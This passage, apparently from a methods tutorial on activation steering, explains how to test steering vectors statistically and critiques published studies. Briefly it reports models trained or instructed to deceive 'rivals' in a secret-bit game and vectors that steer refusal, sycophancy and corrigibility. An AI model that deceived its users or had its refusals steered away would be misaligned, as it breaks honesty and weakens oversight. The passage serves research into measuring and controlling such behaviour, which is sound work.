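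| Average activations | 0.16 | 0.06 |

The paper's method learns a linear map from the activation for a member, such as Paris, to the activation for its category, such as France, and inverts the map to get its vectors. It succeeded much more often than the SVM, with only slightly more side effects. But an edit that breaks one in five unrelated answers is not very specific. Plotting causality against side effects over a range of strengths would give a fairer comparison, because the paper's method at a lower strength might match the SVM's causality of 0.35 with fewer side effects.

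In the same model, random directions of the same length had a causality of 0.0014. This rules out general disruption, but the test is easy to pass. Without steering, the model gives the right answer, so a random direction would have to make one particular wrong country more probable than the right one. A vector that swaps two other countries, such as Spain and Italy, would be a harder control.

Counting wrong answers misses smaller changes in probability. The KL divergence captures them. The researcher collects prompts that have nothing to do with cities, such as the openings of recipes or computer programs, and computes the full next-token distribution with and without the vector. With $\mathcal{N}$ the set of unrelated prompts, the collateral change is the average

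$$\kappa = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{N}} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_\alpha(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

A divergence of 0.1 corresponds to changing a prediction between two tokens from 50–50 to about 71–29. For small pushes, $\kappa$ grows with the square of the strength, as the prediction loss did in the toy model. The researcher should also report a high percentile, because a low average can hide a few prompts on which the output collapsed.

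Researchers can use the same number to match the controls. Luo and colleagues adjusted every vector until $\kappa$ was between 0.09 and 0.11, and Raj matched the divergence of one set of random vectors to within 10% of the real vector's. The match holds only for the prompts used to measure it, so those prompts should not overlap with the ones used for scoring.

Some of the best test prompts are closely related to the target behavior, but steering should not change the model's answers to them in the same way. Luo and colleagues tested their sycophancy vectors on prompts where the user was wrong and on counterparts where the user was right. Across two models and two scoring methods, the vectors improved the score in all four cases when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three when the user was right. In those three cases, the vectors seem to have made the model disagree with the user in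 general, which would not have been apparent from prompts where the user was wrong.

A side effect that is not statistically significant may still be large. Raj chose steering strengths that kept the estimated drop in performance on three benchmarks within three percentage points, then tested other abilities. Accuracy on maths problems fell by an average of 10 points, but the fall was statistically significant in only 14 of 56 steering settings, each tested on just 64 problems.

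### What counts as one observation

What counts as one observation in the statistics depends on the claim. For the claim that one Paris vector works on neutral prompts, each prompt is one observation, provided the prompts are not near-copies of each other. For the claim that differences of means work for cities, each city is one observation, because extra prompts for Paris give no information about Madrid. To claim that texts about Paris reliably yield a good vector, the researcher has to build several vectors from separate sets of texts and count each vector once.

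Using the wrong unit makes results look much more certain than they are. With $C$ concepts and $P$ prompts for each, the standard error of the average effect is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_c^2}{C} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{CP}}$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation between concepts and $\sigma_p$ the standard deviation between prompts within a concept. Suppose both are 1, and a researcher tests 20 concepts on 50 prompts each. The standard error is 0.23. Treating the 1,000 results as independent would give 0.045, about a fifth of the correct value. More prompts would barely help, since the first term depends only on the number of concepts.

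*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) avoids this error by resampling whole groups instead of individual pairs of texts, where each group is one behaviour in one experimental setting. *The Trilemma of Truth* similarly treats the four measurements from one statement as a cluster.

Comparisons between vectors should be paired, which means running both vectors on the same prompts and analysing the difference between their effects on each prompt. If each effect has a standard deviation of 1 and the two have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.63, compared with 1.41 if the vectors were tested on separate prompts. Pairing therefore requires about a fifth as many prompts per vector for the same precision.

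A bootstrap gives the confidence interval. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the observations, with replacement, recomputes the average difference, and repeats this many times (Raj used 10,000). The middle 95% of these averages form the interval. If concepts are the unit, each draw takes a concept with all its prompts.

### How many random vectors, and how many tests

The bootstrap interval shows how much the result might change with other prompts. It does not show how often a control vector would do as well, which takes many control vectors. If $B$ of them are tested and $k$ have an effect at least as large as the real vector's, the p-value is

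$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* uses five control vectors, which can serve as a baseline but not as a significance test, because the smallest possible p-value with five is 0.17. With 20 control vectors, it is 0.048. Raj used 20 per setting and therefore treats comparisons with the extremes of each control distribution as descriptive.

Testing several hypotheses requires more control vectors, because correcting for multiple tests raises the p-values. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. If a corrected value would be lower than the one before it, it is raised to match. Luo and colleagues used three types of control and a threshold of 0.01. With 100 draws of each type, the lowest possible corrected value would have been 3/101, or 0.03, so no vector could have passed. With 320 draws, the p-values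 were 1/321 for each of the two types of random direction and 5/321 for the shuffled vectors. The corrected values were 0.009, 0.009 and 0.016, so the real vector passed the tests against random directions but not the test against shuffled vectors.

Researchers who test many concepts and report which ones work often control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported successes. *The Trilemma of Truth* does this across its 48 combinations.

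Holm's method would be too strict for a search over layers, because neighbouring layers give similar results. Instead, the researcher repeats the entire search for every control vector and compares the Paris vector's best score with the best score from each control. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) used this approach to choose among the features of a sparse autoencoder. Across all features, the largest difference in average activation between two groups was 31.55. The paper recalculated this maximum after each of 200 random relabellings. The recalculated maxima averaged 1.43, and none reached 31.55.

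The final score does not need this correction if the researcher chooses the layer and strength on validation prompts and then scores the vector on new ones. The researcher should still choose the best layer and strength for each control vector on the validation prompts, then score it on the new ones.

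## Variation between prompts and bias from the answer format

A vector can pass all the controls described so far and still push many prompts the wrong way. Suppose a researcher tests the Paris vector on ten prompts, and the logit difference rises by 4 on six of them and falls by 1 on the other four. The mean change is +2, the same as for a vector that raises the logit difference by exactly 2 on every prompt. A confidence interval for the mean doesn't reveal the difference either. With 100 prompts in the same proportions, the 95% interval would run from about 1.5 to 2.5. More prompts would narrow it further, but the logit difference would still fall on 40% of them.

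Prompts like these four are called anti-steerable. A small push along a random direction is as likely to lower the logit difference on a given prompt as to raise it, so random directions give an anti-steerable share of 50% on average. The 40% here is not far from that, even though the mean looks good.

### How common anti-steerable prompts are

Tan and colleagues documented the problem in 2024 with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them written by a language model to test for a trait such as a desire for power. Each question had two options, labelled A and B, which were full statements in some datasets and "Yes" and "No" in others. The researchers fitted the steerability slope to each question separately and counted a question as anti-steerable if its slope was negative.

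In several datasets, almost half the questions were anti-steerable. The slopes usually formed one broad cluster where steering worked well, but often formed two where it worked badly, sometimes with one below zero. The datasets' average slopes had a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two models, so a behaviour that was hard to steer in one model was usually hard to steer in the other.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used the seven types of training prompt mentioned earlier, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself. Vectors trained on each type raised the mean logit difference, but lowered it on 29% to 43% of the test questions, depending on the type. In individual datasets, this share ranged from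 3% to 50%.

Braun and colleagues define anti-steerable by comparing the run steered at a strength of 1 with the unsteered run, whereas the other paper uses the slope, which also depends on negative strengths. The two definitions can disagree. If a prompt's logit difference is −3 at a strength of −1, 0 without steering and −0.5 at a strength of 1, its slope is +1.25, even though adding the vector made the intended answer less likely. The comparison with the unsteered run is the right one for claims about what adding the vector does.

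### Predicting which vectors will be unreliable

Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict both the size of the effect and the share of anti-steerable prompts. One is directional agreement, the average cosine between the vector $v$ and the difference $d_i$ within each training pair:

$$\bar c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{v\cdot d_i}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert d_i\rVert}$$

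The other is how well the two classes separate along the vector. With $m^+$ and $m^-$ the class means of the activations' coordinates along it, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ their standard deviations,

$$d' = \frac{|m^+ - m^-|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)/2}}$$

The two classes barely overlapped in the datasets where steering worked best but overlapped heavily where it worked worst. In the worst datasets, many of the individual differences were also nearly perpendicular to the steering vector.

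A shortage of training texts doesn't explain the poor results. With 200 to 500 texts, vectors built from different samples of the same dataset had cosine similarities above 0.99 with each other, so more texts of the same kind would hardly have changed them. In a thesis that extends this work, Braun concludes that one direction is too simple a description of some behaviours. Tan and colleagues also raise the possibility that some datasets combine several behaviours that the model represents separately. The average of their directions might then suit none of them.

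Bhattarai and Alhanai also tested directional agreement in their six newer models. It correlated with the steerability slope at between 0.63 and 0.82. The correlation was still 0.65 after they removed average differences between datasets, and 0.68 after they removed those between layers. But they predicted the slope of the mean, so their results don't show what share of prompts are anti-steerable in newer models.

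A researcher can compute directional agreement for the Paris vector before any steering. But each pair's difference is included in the average it is compared with, which inflates the agreement in small samples. If the differences were equally long and all perpendicular to each other, the agreement would still be $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.2 with 25 pairs. Comparing each pair with a vector built from the other pairs avoids this.

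Good separation doesn't guarantee that a direction has the right sign for steering. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) found 15 combinations of model and concept in which a direction separated the classes well and pointed towards the positive examples, yet adding it steered the model away from the concept. Some steering methods choose directions by how well they detect a concept, and reversing selected directions in one such method improved its steering by up to 138%.

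### When the effect depends on the answer's letter

Tan and colleagues found that the letter of the intended answer was one property that separated questions that steered well from those that steered badly. Many vectors worked much better when the intended answer had a particular letter, even though the researchers had randomised the letters when building the vectors. That letter was B for a dataset about accepting neutral changes to the model's goals and A for one about the model identifying itself as a language model. In datasets with "Yes" and "No" options, steering generally worked better when the intended answer was "Yes".

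Steerability bias is a difference in how far the vector moves the answer depending on the answer format. It is distinct from a model's ordinary preference for, say, the first option, which is also present in the unsteered run and so disappears when the researcher subtracts that run.

Suppose a vector changes the logit difference by $c + b$ when the intended answer is A and by $c - b$ when it is B. With $c = 1$ and $b = 1.5$, the changes are +2.5 and −0.5. In a test set with equal numbers of both, the mean change is +1, but half the prompts are anti-steerable. Balancing the test set therefore gives the right average but hides the bias. Balancing the training texts removes any letter component that is the same in every pair, but the later layers may still respond differently to the vector when the options are swapped, which may be why the bias remained.

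The letter explains only part of the variation. If the changes in this example also vary with a standard deviation of 1 within each letter, the letter accounts for $1.5^2/(1.5^2+1^2)$, or 69% of the variance. Tan and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for their datasets and found that the letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained a large share of the variance in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

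*What Does Activation Steering Control?* tested the letters more directly, by keeping each vector fixed and changing what the letters stood for. Its main dataset, NormBank, labels the same behaviour as taboo, normal or expected depending on the circumstances. While building the vectors, the researchers always used A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then reassigned the letters and measured two changes in log-likelihood, one for the letters that the labels had originally and one for the letters that they had now. These are the averages over four models, after subtracting the effect of random directions:

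| Meaning of A, B and C in the test | Change following the old letters | Change following the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (as built) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

With the original answer letters, the vectors seem to control judgments about social norms. After the researchers reassigned the letters, the vectors mostly kept favouring the old ones, and in two cases they moved the answer slightly away from the intended meaning. This was largely because of where the researchers read the activations. When they built the vectors from activations recorded before the options appeared, the shift in probability toward the old letters fell from 0.218 to 0.004.

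This isn't true of every dataset. On Social Chemistry 101, which labels actions as bad, OK or good, the effect followed the meaning more than the letters under all five reassignments. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the effect followed the letters in three models and the meaning in a Qwen model. The test takes little extra work because it needs no new vector, so there is little reason to assume either result without running it.

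### Answer bias in tests of truthfulness

A related error can make a vector that favours one answer look like a vector for truthfulness. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied models in a game about a secret bit (0 or 1). A user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for the bit, and the model is trained or instructed to tell allies the truth and give rivals the opposite answer. In one version the prompt includes the bit, and in another the model has to work it out by comparing two numbers.

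Jayabahu trained a probe on conversations with allies to detect whether the bit was 1, then added its direction during conversations with rivals. Here are the shares of truthful answers with the direction subtracted and with it added, at equal strength:

| Model and test | Truthful when the bit was 1 | Truthful when the bit was 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, bit worked out, layer 40 | 52.6% → 68.9% | 18.6% → 11.4% |
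| Gemma-2-9B, bit stated, layer 32 | 16.1% → 85.7% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, bit stated, layer 24, stronger push | 0% → 100% | 100% → 0% |

In the Qwen model, the push raised the share of "1" answers from 52.6% to 68.9% when the bit was 1 and from 81.4% to 88.6% when it was 0. The share of truthful answers therefore rose in the first case and fell in the second. Because the gain was larger than the loss, the overall share of truthful answers rose by about five percentage points. A researcher who reported only that number could have claimed a small improvement in truthfulness.

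The second row of the table is more misleading. When the bit was 0, the model always gave rivals a false answer, so a push towards "1" could not make it less truthful. Across all trials, truthful answers rose from 8% to 43%. Testing only the trials where the bit was 1 would have made the vector seem to increase truthfulness even more, while testing only the trials where the bit was 0 would have made it seem to have no effect. At layer 24, a stronger push completely determined the answer, whatever the bit was.

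To avoid this, researchers need prompts from both classes on which the unsteered model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They should also record the logit difference between "1" and "0", which can change even when no answer flips. A vector that makes the model more truthful would raise this difference when the bit is 1 and lower it when the bit is 0, while a vector that favours "1" would raise it in both cases.

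The results don't show whether the direction represents the true bit or the answer the model should give, because the probe was trained on trials where the model talks to an ally and the two are the same. If the push had made the model represent the bit as 1, and the model had kept deceiving rivals, it should have answered "1" less often. It answered "1" more often, which suggests that the push acted on the answer. Jayabahu doesn't draw a conclusion about the mechanism, since adding the same push on every trial can't distinguish between the possibilities.

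### When an answer token stands for behaviour

Researchers who score the answer letter usually want to know what the model would write or do without options. Tan and colleagues gave two reasons for trusting the letter. First, "A" and "B" consistently had the two highest logits, so the model was choosing between them. Second, earlier work had found that once a model writes a letter, the rest of its response usually fits that option. Both reasons concern multiple-choice prompts, so they don't show that the model would behave the same way without options.

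In ordinary text, the first token can have almost no effect on the final answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) made unsteered models begin their responses with each of their 20 most likely first tokens, then checked whether the full answer was correct. Gemma4-31B-it put nearly all its probability on a single first token, but its answers were correct about as often when it started with one of the others. In one model without further training, however, accuracy fell from 70% with the most likely token to 55% with the 20th. A steering vector could therefore greatly change the first token of a free response without changing its conclusion.

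Pres and colleagues gave an early example of the gap in 2024, when they steered Llama 2 7B Chat to be corrigible, meaning willing to accept changes to itself. When asked to authorise a more formal tone, with "yes" and "no" as options A and B, the steered model chose "yes". When asked the same question without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. This is one prompt, but the wider test gave a similar result. The vector made corrigible continuations slightly less likely in the cases where the unsteered preference was weakest.

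Two 2026 studies compared the formats on more text, using published vectors or building new ones by the same method. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* used published vectors for Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and had three language models rate 918 free responses. Their ratings correlated at 0.93 with human scores on a sample of 180. Raj tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 24 prompts per behaviour, with one language model as the judge.

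| Behaviour | Llama-2: multiple choice | Llama-2: free text | Raj: free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Slightly less | More | More |
| Refusal | Much more | No clear change | No increase |
| Hallucination | More | More | More with either sign |

In both studies, adding the refusal vector did not increase refusals in free text. In Raj's tests, the average refusal rating was 2.62 out of 4 without steering, 2.51 with the vector added and 2.25 with it subtracted. The Llama-2 models showed the opposite mismatch for sycophancy, where the multiple-choice score fell by 0.48 while the free responses became more sycophantic. A researcher who relied on the multiple-choice answers would have kept the refusal vector and rejected the sycophancy vector.

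Some of the disagreement may come from steering strength. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* used each evaluation's own steering strengths, and Raj limited the strength to protect the models' performance on three benchmarks. So the comparisons show that conclusions can differ between formats as researchers normally use them, but not that the format alone causes the difference.

### Self-reports and choices

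In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compared what models say about their own risk-taking with the risks they take. They used two questionnaires and two gambling tasks from psychology. In the tasks, the player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon for a growing reward, but loses it by going too far. They tested nine ways of building a risk vector in four models, and used the same layers and strengths for the questionnaires and the tasks. They counted an effect if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average for random directions.

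Vectors built from descriptions of a risk-taking personality had a clear effect on the questionnaires in 31 of 40 tests, but on the gambling tasks in none of 40. Vectors built from the model's own choices in a gambling task changed its behaviour in all 16 tests, with a median effect of 42 standard deviations, but their median effect on the questionnaires was within the range for random directions. Vectors built from instructions to take or avoid risks in a specific task affected both, but only 32% of their effect on behaviour remained after the researchers removed wording cues, such as references to large quantities, from the vectors.

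The researchers then summed one vector of each kind, with opposite signs. Depending on the model, 69% to 89% of these combinations produced questionnaire answers that showed one attitude to risk and choices that showed the opposite. A questionnaire score is therefore poor evidence of how steering has changed a model's choices.

But the vectors that changed behaviour may not represent risk-taking in general either. On the other gambling task, the own-choice vectors kept only 7% of their effect, so they could encode something as narrow as how many cards to turn over. Kocielnik and colleagues also measured the behaviour from the probabilities of answer tokens, not from free text. Their result therefore shows that two token scores meant to measure the same trait can give different results.

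### What to report

A histogram of the change in logit difference on each prompt shows most of what averaging removes. The share of prompts that moved the wrong way should appear next to it, with an interval. If 30% of 50 prompts moved the wrong way, the 95% interval is roughly 17% to 43%, while with 500 prompts it is 26% to 34%. This share counts a fall of 0.01 the same as a fall of 3, so it also helps to give the share of prompts on which the logit difference fell by more than a threshold chosen in advance, such as 0.5.

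Results for multiple-choice questions should be reported separately by the letter and wording of the intended answer, and also by the correct answer if the claim is about truthfulness or accuracy. The Paris prompts have no answer options, but the vector's effect can similarly depend on their sentence patterns. If the vector works after "has just moved to" and fails after "meeting will be in", a combined average doesn't describe its effect on either pattern.

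Researchers should generate text from the steered and unsteered models on the same prompts, at the strength used for the token scores, and choose the samples they publish at random. A model that assigns "Paris" a high probability could produce a sensible sentence about someone's new flat or "Paris Paris Paris". In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, the average coherence rating was 49.3 for steered text and about 88 for text from prompted models, a difference that a score for one token would not have revealed.

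Responses that fail completely should be counted separately. In 12 of Raj's 288 sets of matched responses, at least one response had not ended after 4,096 tokens. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven with the refusal vector subtracted and five with the hallucination vector added. Raj removed these sets before the judge rated the rest, so the average ratings leave out some of the worst effects of steering.

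## Checking whether the vector acts directly on the output word

A steering vector can raise the probability of "Paris" in two ways. It may point towards the row for "Paris" in the unembedding, which raises that word's logit even if no later layer responds to the vector. Alternatively, later layers may process the vector as information about the city and change what they add to the residual stream, as they would if the prompt had mentioned Paris. The controls described so far don't distinguish between these. A vector copied from the unembedding row for "Paris" would probably raise the word's probability more than random directions do, lower it when subtracted, and not raise the probability of "Tokyo", even though the vector encodes only a word in the output vocabulary.

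### Splitting the effect into two parts

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a vector inserted at the last token is still part of the sum when that sum reaches the unembedding. This lets a researcher calculate how much of the effect comes from the vector itself. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the root-mean-square sizes of the final vector in the unsteered and steered runs, and $\Gamma$ the learned weights that the final normalisation applies to each dimension. Define $g = \Gamma\,[\gamma(\text{Paris}) - \gamma(\text{Tokyo})]$. With $R(\alpha)$ the sum of the later layers' outputs, as before, and $L_0$ the unsteered logit difference, the change in logit difference is

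$$\Delta\text{LD} = \frac{\alpha\, g\cdot v}{r_1} + \frac{g\cdot[R(\alpha) - R(0)]}{r_1} + L_0\left(\frac{r_0}{r_1} - 1\right)$$

The first term is the direct contribution and the second is the processed one. The third appears because a longer final vector shrinks any preference for one city over the other that the prompt already produced, and it is zero if the two cities are equally likely before steering. Suppose, for illustration, that they are equally likely, $\alpha\,g\cdot v$ is 60, the later layers add another 35 along $g$, and $r_1$ is 50. The direct part is then $60/50 = 1.2$ and the processed part is $35/50 = 0.7$, which add up to the rise of 1.9 in the running example.

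If the researcher adds the vector only at earlier tokens, the direct term is zero, since any effect has to arrive through attention.

The processed part includes everything the later layers do differently, and a late layer might only amplify whichever word is already most likely. A large processed part therefore doesn't prove that the model represents "Paris" as a city.

### The logit lens

The direct term uses an older tool called the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to an activation from an intermediate layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

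$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

where $W_U$ is the whole unembedding matrix. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, gives an example from Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the lens shows fillers such as "been" and "not" in the lower layers, "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

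Researchers can apply the same operation to a steering vector $v$ and rank all tokens by $\Gamma\gamma(y)\cdot v$. The vector's output alignment is high if "Paris" ranks near the top. This takes one matrix multiplication and no steering, so it would be convenient if it predicted which vectors work.

### Can the logit lens predict steering?

Jayadev Billa tested this in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, though the main predictor came from the activations and not from the vector. For a family of $N$ prompts with correct next tokens $t_i$, it is the share of prompts on which the logit lens already ranks the correct token first at layer $\ell$:

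$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_y\ \gamma(y)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell^{(i)}) = t_i\Big]$$

Billa wrote 25 controlled families of prompts, each with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "even" and "odd". Each family had about 22 items per answer and used the same templates for both. The steering vector was the difference of means between prompts with one answer and prompts with the other. Billa added it to the second group and recorded how much the first answer's probability rose.

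Across the 23 or 24 families that could be scored in each of five models, a family's highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest rise in target probability. In Llama-3.1-8B, the continent vector, whose family had a peak $A_{\text{lin}}$ of 0.70, raised the probability of its target by 0.77. Parity vectors typically raised the probability of their targets by less than 0.01.

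The correlation depends on how uniform the families are. It was only 0.18, which is not significant, among families that differed in prompt format, number of possible answers and number of examples. Billa's explanation, which the controlled families support, is that these differences hid the relationship. But a researcher studying a new concept usually has less uniform prompts, so the forecast may be worse in practice.

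Many of the controlled families also have an $A_{\text{lin}}$ near zero and barely steer, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Among families with $A_{\text{lin}}$ above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B (9 families) and Gemma-2-2B (12 families). It stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models.

Depth is another possible explanation, since both $A_{\text{lin}}$ and the steering effect grow towards the end of the network. Billa compared them layer by layer in Gemma-2-2B, using five less uniform families. The pooled rank correlation over 130 family-layer combinations was 0.78, and the partial correlation controlling for layer number was 0.51. For geography alone, the partial correlation was 0.37 and no longer significant. Controlling for layer number removes only a straight-line trend, but in all five families $A_{\text{lin}}$ was zero up to layer 15 and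 rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. Some of the remaining 0.51 may therefore still come from depth.

The size of the push is a bigger problem. Billa added raw mean differences, whose lengths varied enormously. These are the eight controlled families in Gemma-2-2B for which the paper reports the length:

| Family | Peak $A_{\text{lin}}$ | Largest rise in probability | Target's rank when the vector goes through the logit lens | Vector length |
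|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 0.41 | 0.198 | 3 | 112.5 |
| Material | 0.38 | 0.167 | 1 | 132.8 |
| Solid or liquid | 0.21 | 0.146 | 1 | 117.2 |
| Mammal or bird | 0.42 | 0.132 | 8 | 57.8 |
| Day or night | 0.13 | 0.064 | 1 | 97.1 |
| Singular or plural | 0.14 | 0.050 | 1 | 38.4 |
| Even or odd | 0.27 | 0.006 | 15,198 | 13.9 |
| Natural or artificial | 0.00 | 0.000 | 220,916 | 2.4 |

In these eight rows, the rise in probability has a rank correlation of 0.90 with the vector's length and 0.67 with $A_{\text{lin}}$. Billa picked the rows to span the full range, so they can't establish which is the better predictor, but the higher correlation with length is a reason to repeat the test with vectors of equal relative length. The parity vector may have failed because it was about an eighth as long as the continent vector, or because it pointed nowhere near its target.

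The paper is inconsistent about some families. It reports a peak $A_{\text{lin}}$ for parity of 0.02 in one place and 0.27 in others, and whether parity confirms or contradicts the forecast depends on which value is correct. For gender in Gemma-2-2B, it reports a rise in probability of 0.151 in one table but 0.012 in the discussion of failures.

### Does the argument behind the forecast hold?

Billa explains the correlation by treating the readout as approximately linear. Writing $C$ for the final normalisation followed by the unembedding, and $d$ for the steering vector,

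$$C(h+d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$$

On this account, steering works when $C(d)$ gives the target a high score. But normalisation sets every vector to the same size, so $C(2d) = C(d)$, and the formula implies that doubling the strength changes nothing. The exact relation, with $r(\cdot)$ the root-mean-square size, is a weighted sum:

$$C(h+d) = \frac{r(h)\,C(h) + r(d)\,C(d)}{r(h+d)}$$

For a perpendicular push a tenth as long as the activation, the vector's weight is only about 0.1, as calculated earlier, so Billa's version overstates the vector's contribution about tenfold. The approximation still ranks the tokens correctly, because normalisation rescales the vector without changing which tokens it favours, but it doesn't show how strongly the vector pushes them directly. This may partly explain why the target's score in $C(d)$ predicted steering less well than $A_{\text{lin}}$ did, with correlations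 of 0.73 to 0.84 in three models.

Even the exact version leaves out the later layers. That matters little at layer 23 of 26 and a great deal at layer 13.

$A_{\text{lin}}$ counts how often the unembedding turns an activation into the target word, and the outcome is the probability that the same unembedding gives to that word. The vectors also came from prompts that the target word completes, read when the model was about to produce it, so they will tend to encode "say this word next". One would expect a high correlation if the vectors mostly acted directly on the output word. The correlation therefore supports using $A_{\text{lin}}$ to forecast whether a word's probability will rise, but it is little evidence that later layers use the concept.

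The forecast may not be specific to the model. $A_{\text{lin}}$ measured in Gemma-2-2B had a correlation of 0.88 with steering effects in Llama-3.1-8B, nearly as high as the correlation for $A_{\text{lin}}$ measured in Llama itself. This may be because some families have prompts that most models answer well.

Billa also steered prompts about London towards "Paris". In Gemma-2-2B, adding the vector at layer 22 changed the continuation of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France", while steering at the middle layer had no effect. Once a model has written "Paris", it will add "France" whatever made it write that, so the longer text isn't evidence that the vector represents a concept. At the middle layer, the answer may not have reached the last token yet, so a vector read there would contain little about the city. Other researchers have steered successfully from middle layers with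 vectors read elsewhere. Choosing the layer on held-out data remains safer than relying on $A_{\text{lin}}$.

### Vectors trained at the last layer

A vector added after the last layer can only act directly on the output word. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train vectors one at a time to improve the maths answers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last-layer vector raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 24.8% to 38.7% when the model always chose its most likely token.

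The logit lens showed that the vector favoured the token "To". Its dot product with the unembedding row for "To" was 42.5, about twice that of any other token, and the cosine was 0.37, compared with 0.16 for the next token. Most of the vector's effect fell on the first word of the answer. When the researchers removed the vector and appended "To" to each prompt instead, accuracy was 35.5%, which recovered about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector similarly favoured "Step" but improved accuracy much less.

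Even a large change in what a model goes on to do doesn't rule out that the vector acted directly on the opening word, because that word becomes part of the text the model continues from.

The vector trained one layer earlier acted through both routes. The researchers separated them by changing where they added the vector. It still helped when added after the final layer, but less than when it passed through that layer. It kept over half its gain when added between the layer's attention step and its feed-forward network. The part of the effect that depended on the final layer's processing therefore came mainly from the feed-forward network, whose output changed in response to the vector.

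### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens ignores the later layers, so it is less reliable further from the output. The Jacobian lens also estimates how those layers respond. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's July 2026 paper with the Spanish and French experiment, used the Jacobian lens to obtain its token directions.

A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. Here it records how much each number in the final residual stream changes when an intermediate activation changes slightly. For a single token position, it splits into the same two routes as before:

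$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell} = I + \frac{\partial R}{\partial h_\ell}$$

The identity matrix $I$ carries the vector straight to the output, and the second term is the later layers' response. The logit lens keeps only $I$. The Jacobian lens instead uses an average over prompts $x$, source positions $t$ and all positions $t'$ from there onwards:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

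The Anthropic researchers averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. This gives each token $y$ a direction, which *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes as $J_\ell^\top\Gamma^\top\gamma(y)$. The dot product of this direction with a steering vector estimates how much the vector would raise the token's score at the current position or a later one. On the spider prompt in Gemma-3-4B, the Jacobian lens showed "spiders" from layer 21, several layers before the logit lens did.

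**What averaging removes.** A slope on one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the use it is making of the concept in that sentence. Averaging is meant to keep the first. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the size of the lens's response to a direction $v$ of length one is a product:

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

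Here $a$ is the average size of the effect on single prompts, and $\rho_\tau$ and $\rho_c$, which lie between 0 and 1, are its consistency across later positions and across contexts. Suppose a direction moves the final activation by 10 units one way on half of all prompts and by 10 units the opposite way on the rest. Then $a$ is 10 but $\rho_c$ is 0, so the lens fails to detect the direction even though it strongly affects the activation on every prompt. An effect that alternates in sign from one token to the next also cancels out.

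The averaged Jacobian may therefore behave unlike any of the Jacobians that went into it. In four open models, Ostrow and colleagues found that the averaged Jacobian stretched its inputs by visibly different amounts than Jacobians on single prompts did.

A slope describes the effect of a tiny change, but a steering vector's length is often a sizeable fraction of the activation's. Take a neuron that outputs zero until its input exceeds 3, then outputs the excess. At an input of 0 its slope is zero, yet adding 5 to the input makes it output 2. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that the straight-line approximation works over a smaller range where the function curves more. In Qwen3-8B, they found that this curvature caused larger errors at earlier layers.

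They also give a reason to expect the average to do better than a single slope. If activations were normally distributed, the averaged Jacobian would equal the best straight-line fit over the model's whole range of activations. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from normal because a few values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

For a single steering experiment, the slope on the actual prompt, from the insertion point to the next token, is more relevant. The researcher can measure it by steering at a very small strength. If this slope predicts the effect at full strength, the model is responding roughly linearly. If it doesn't, neither lens can replace measuring the effect at full strength.

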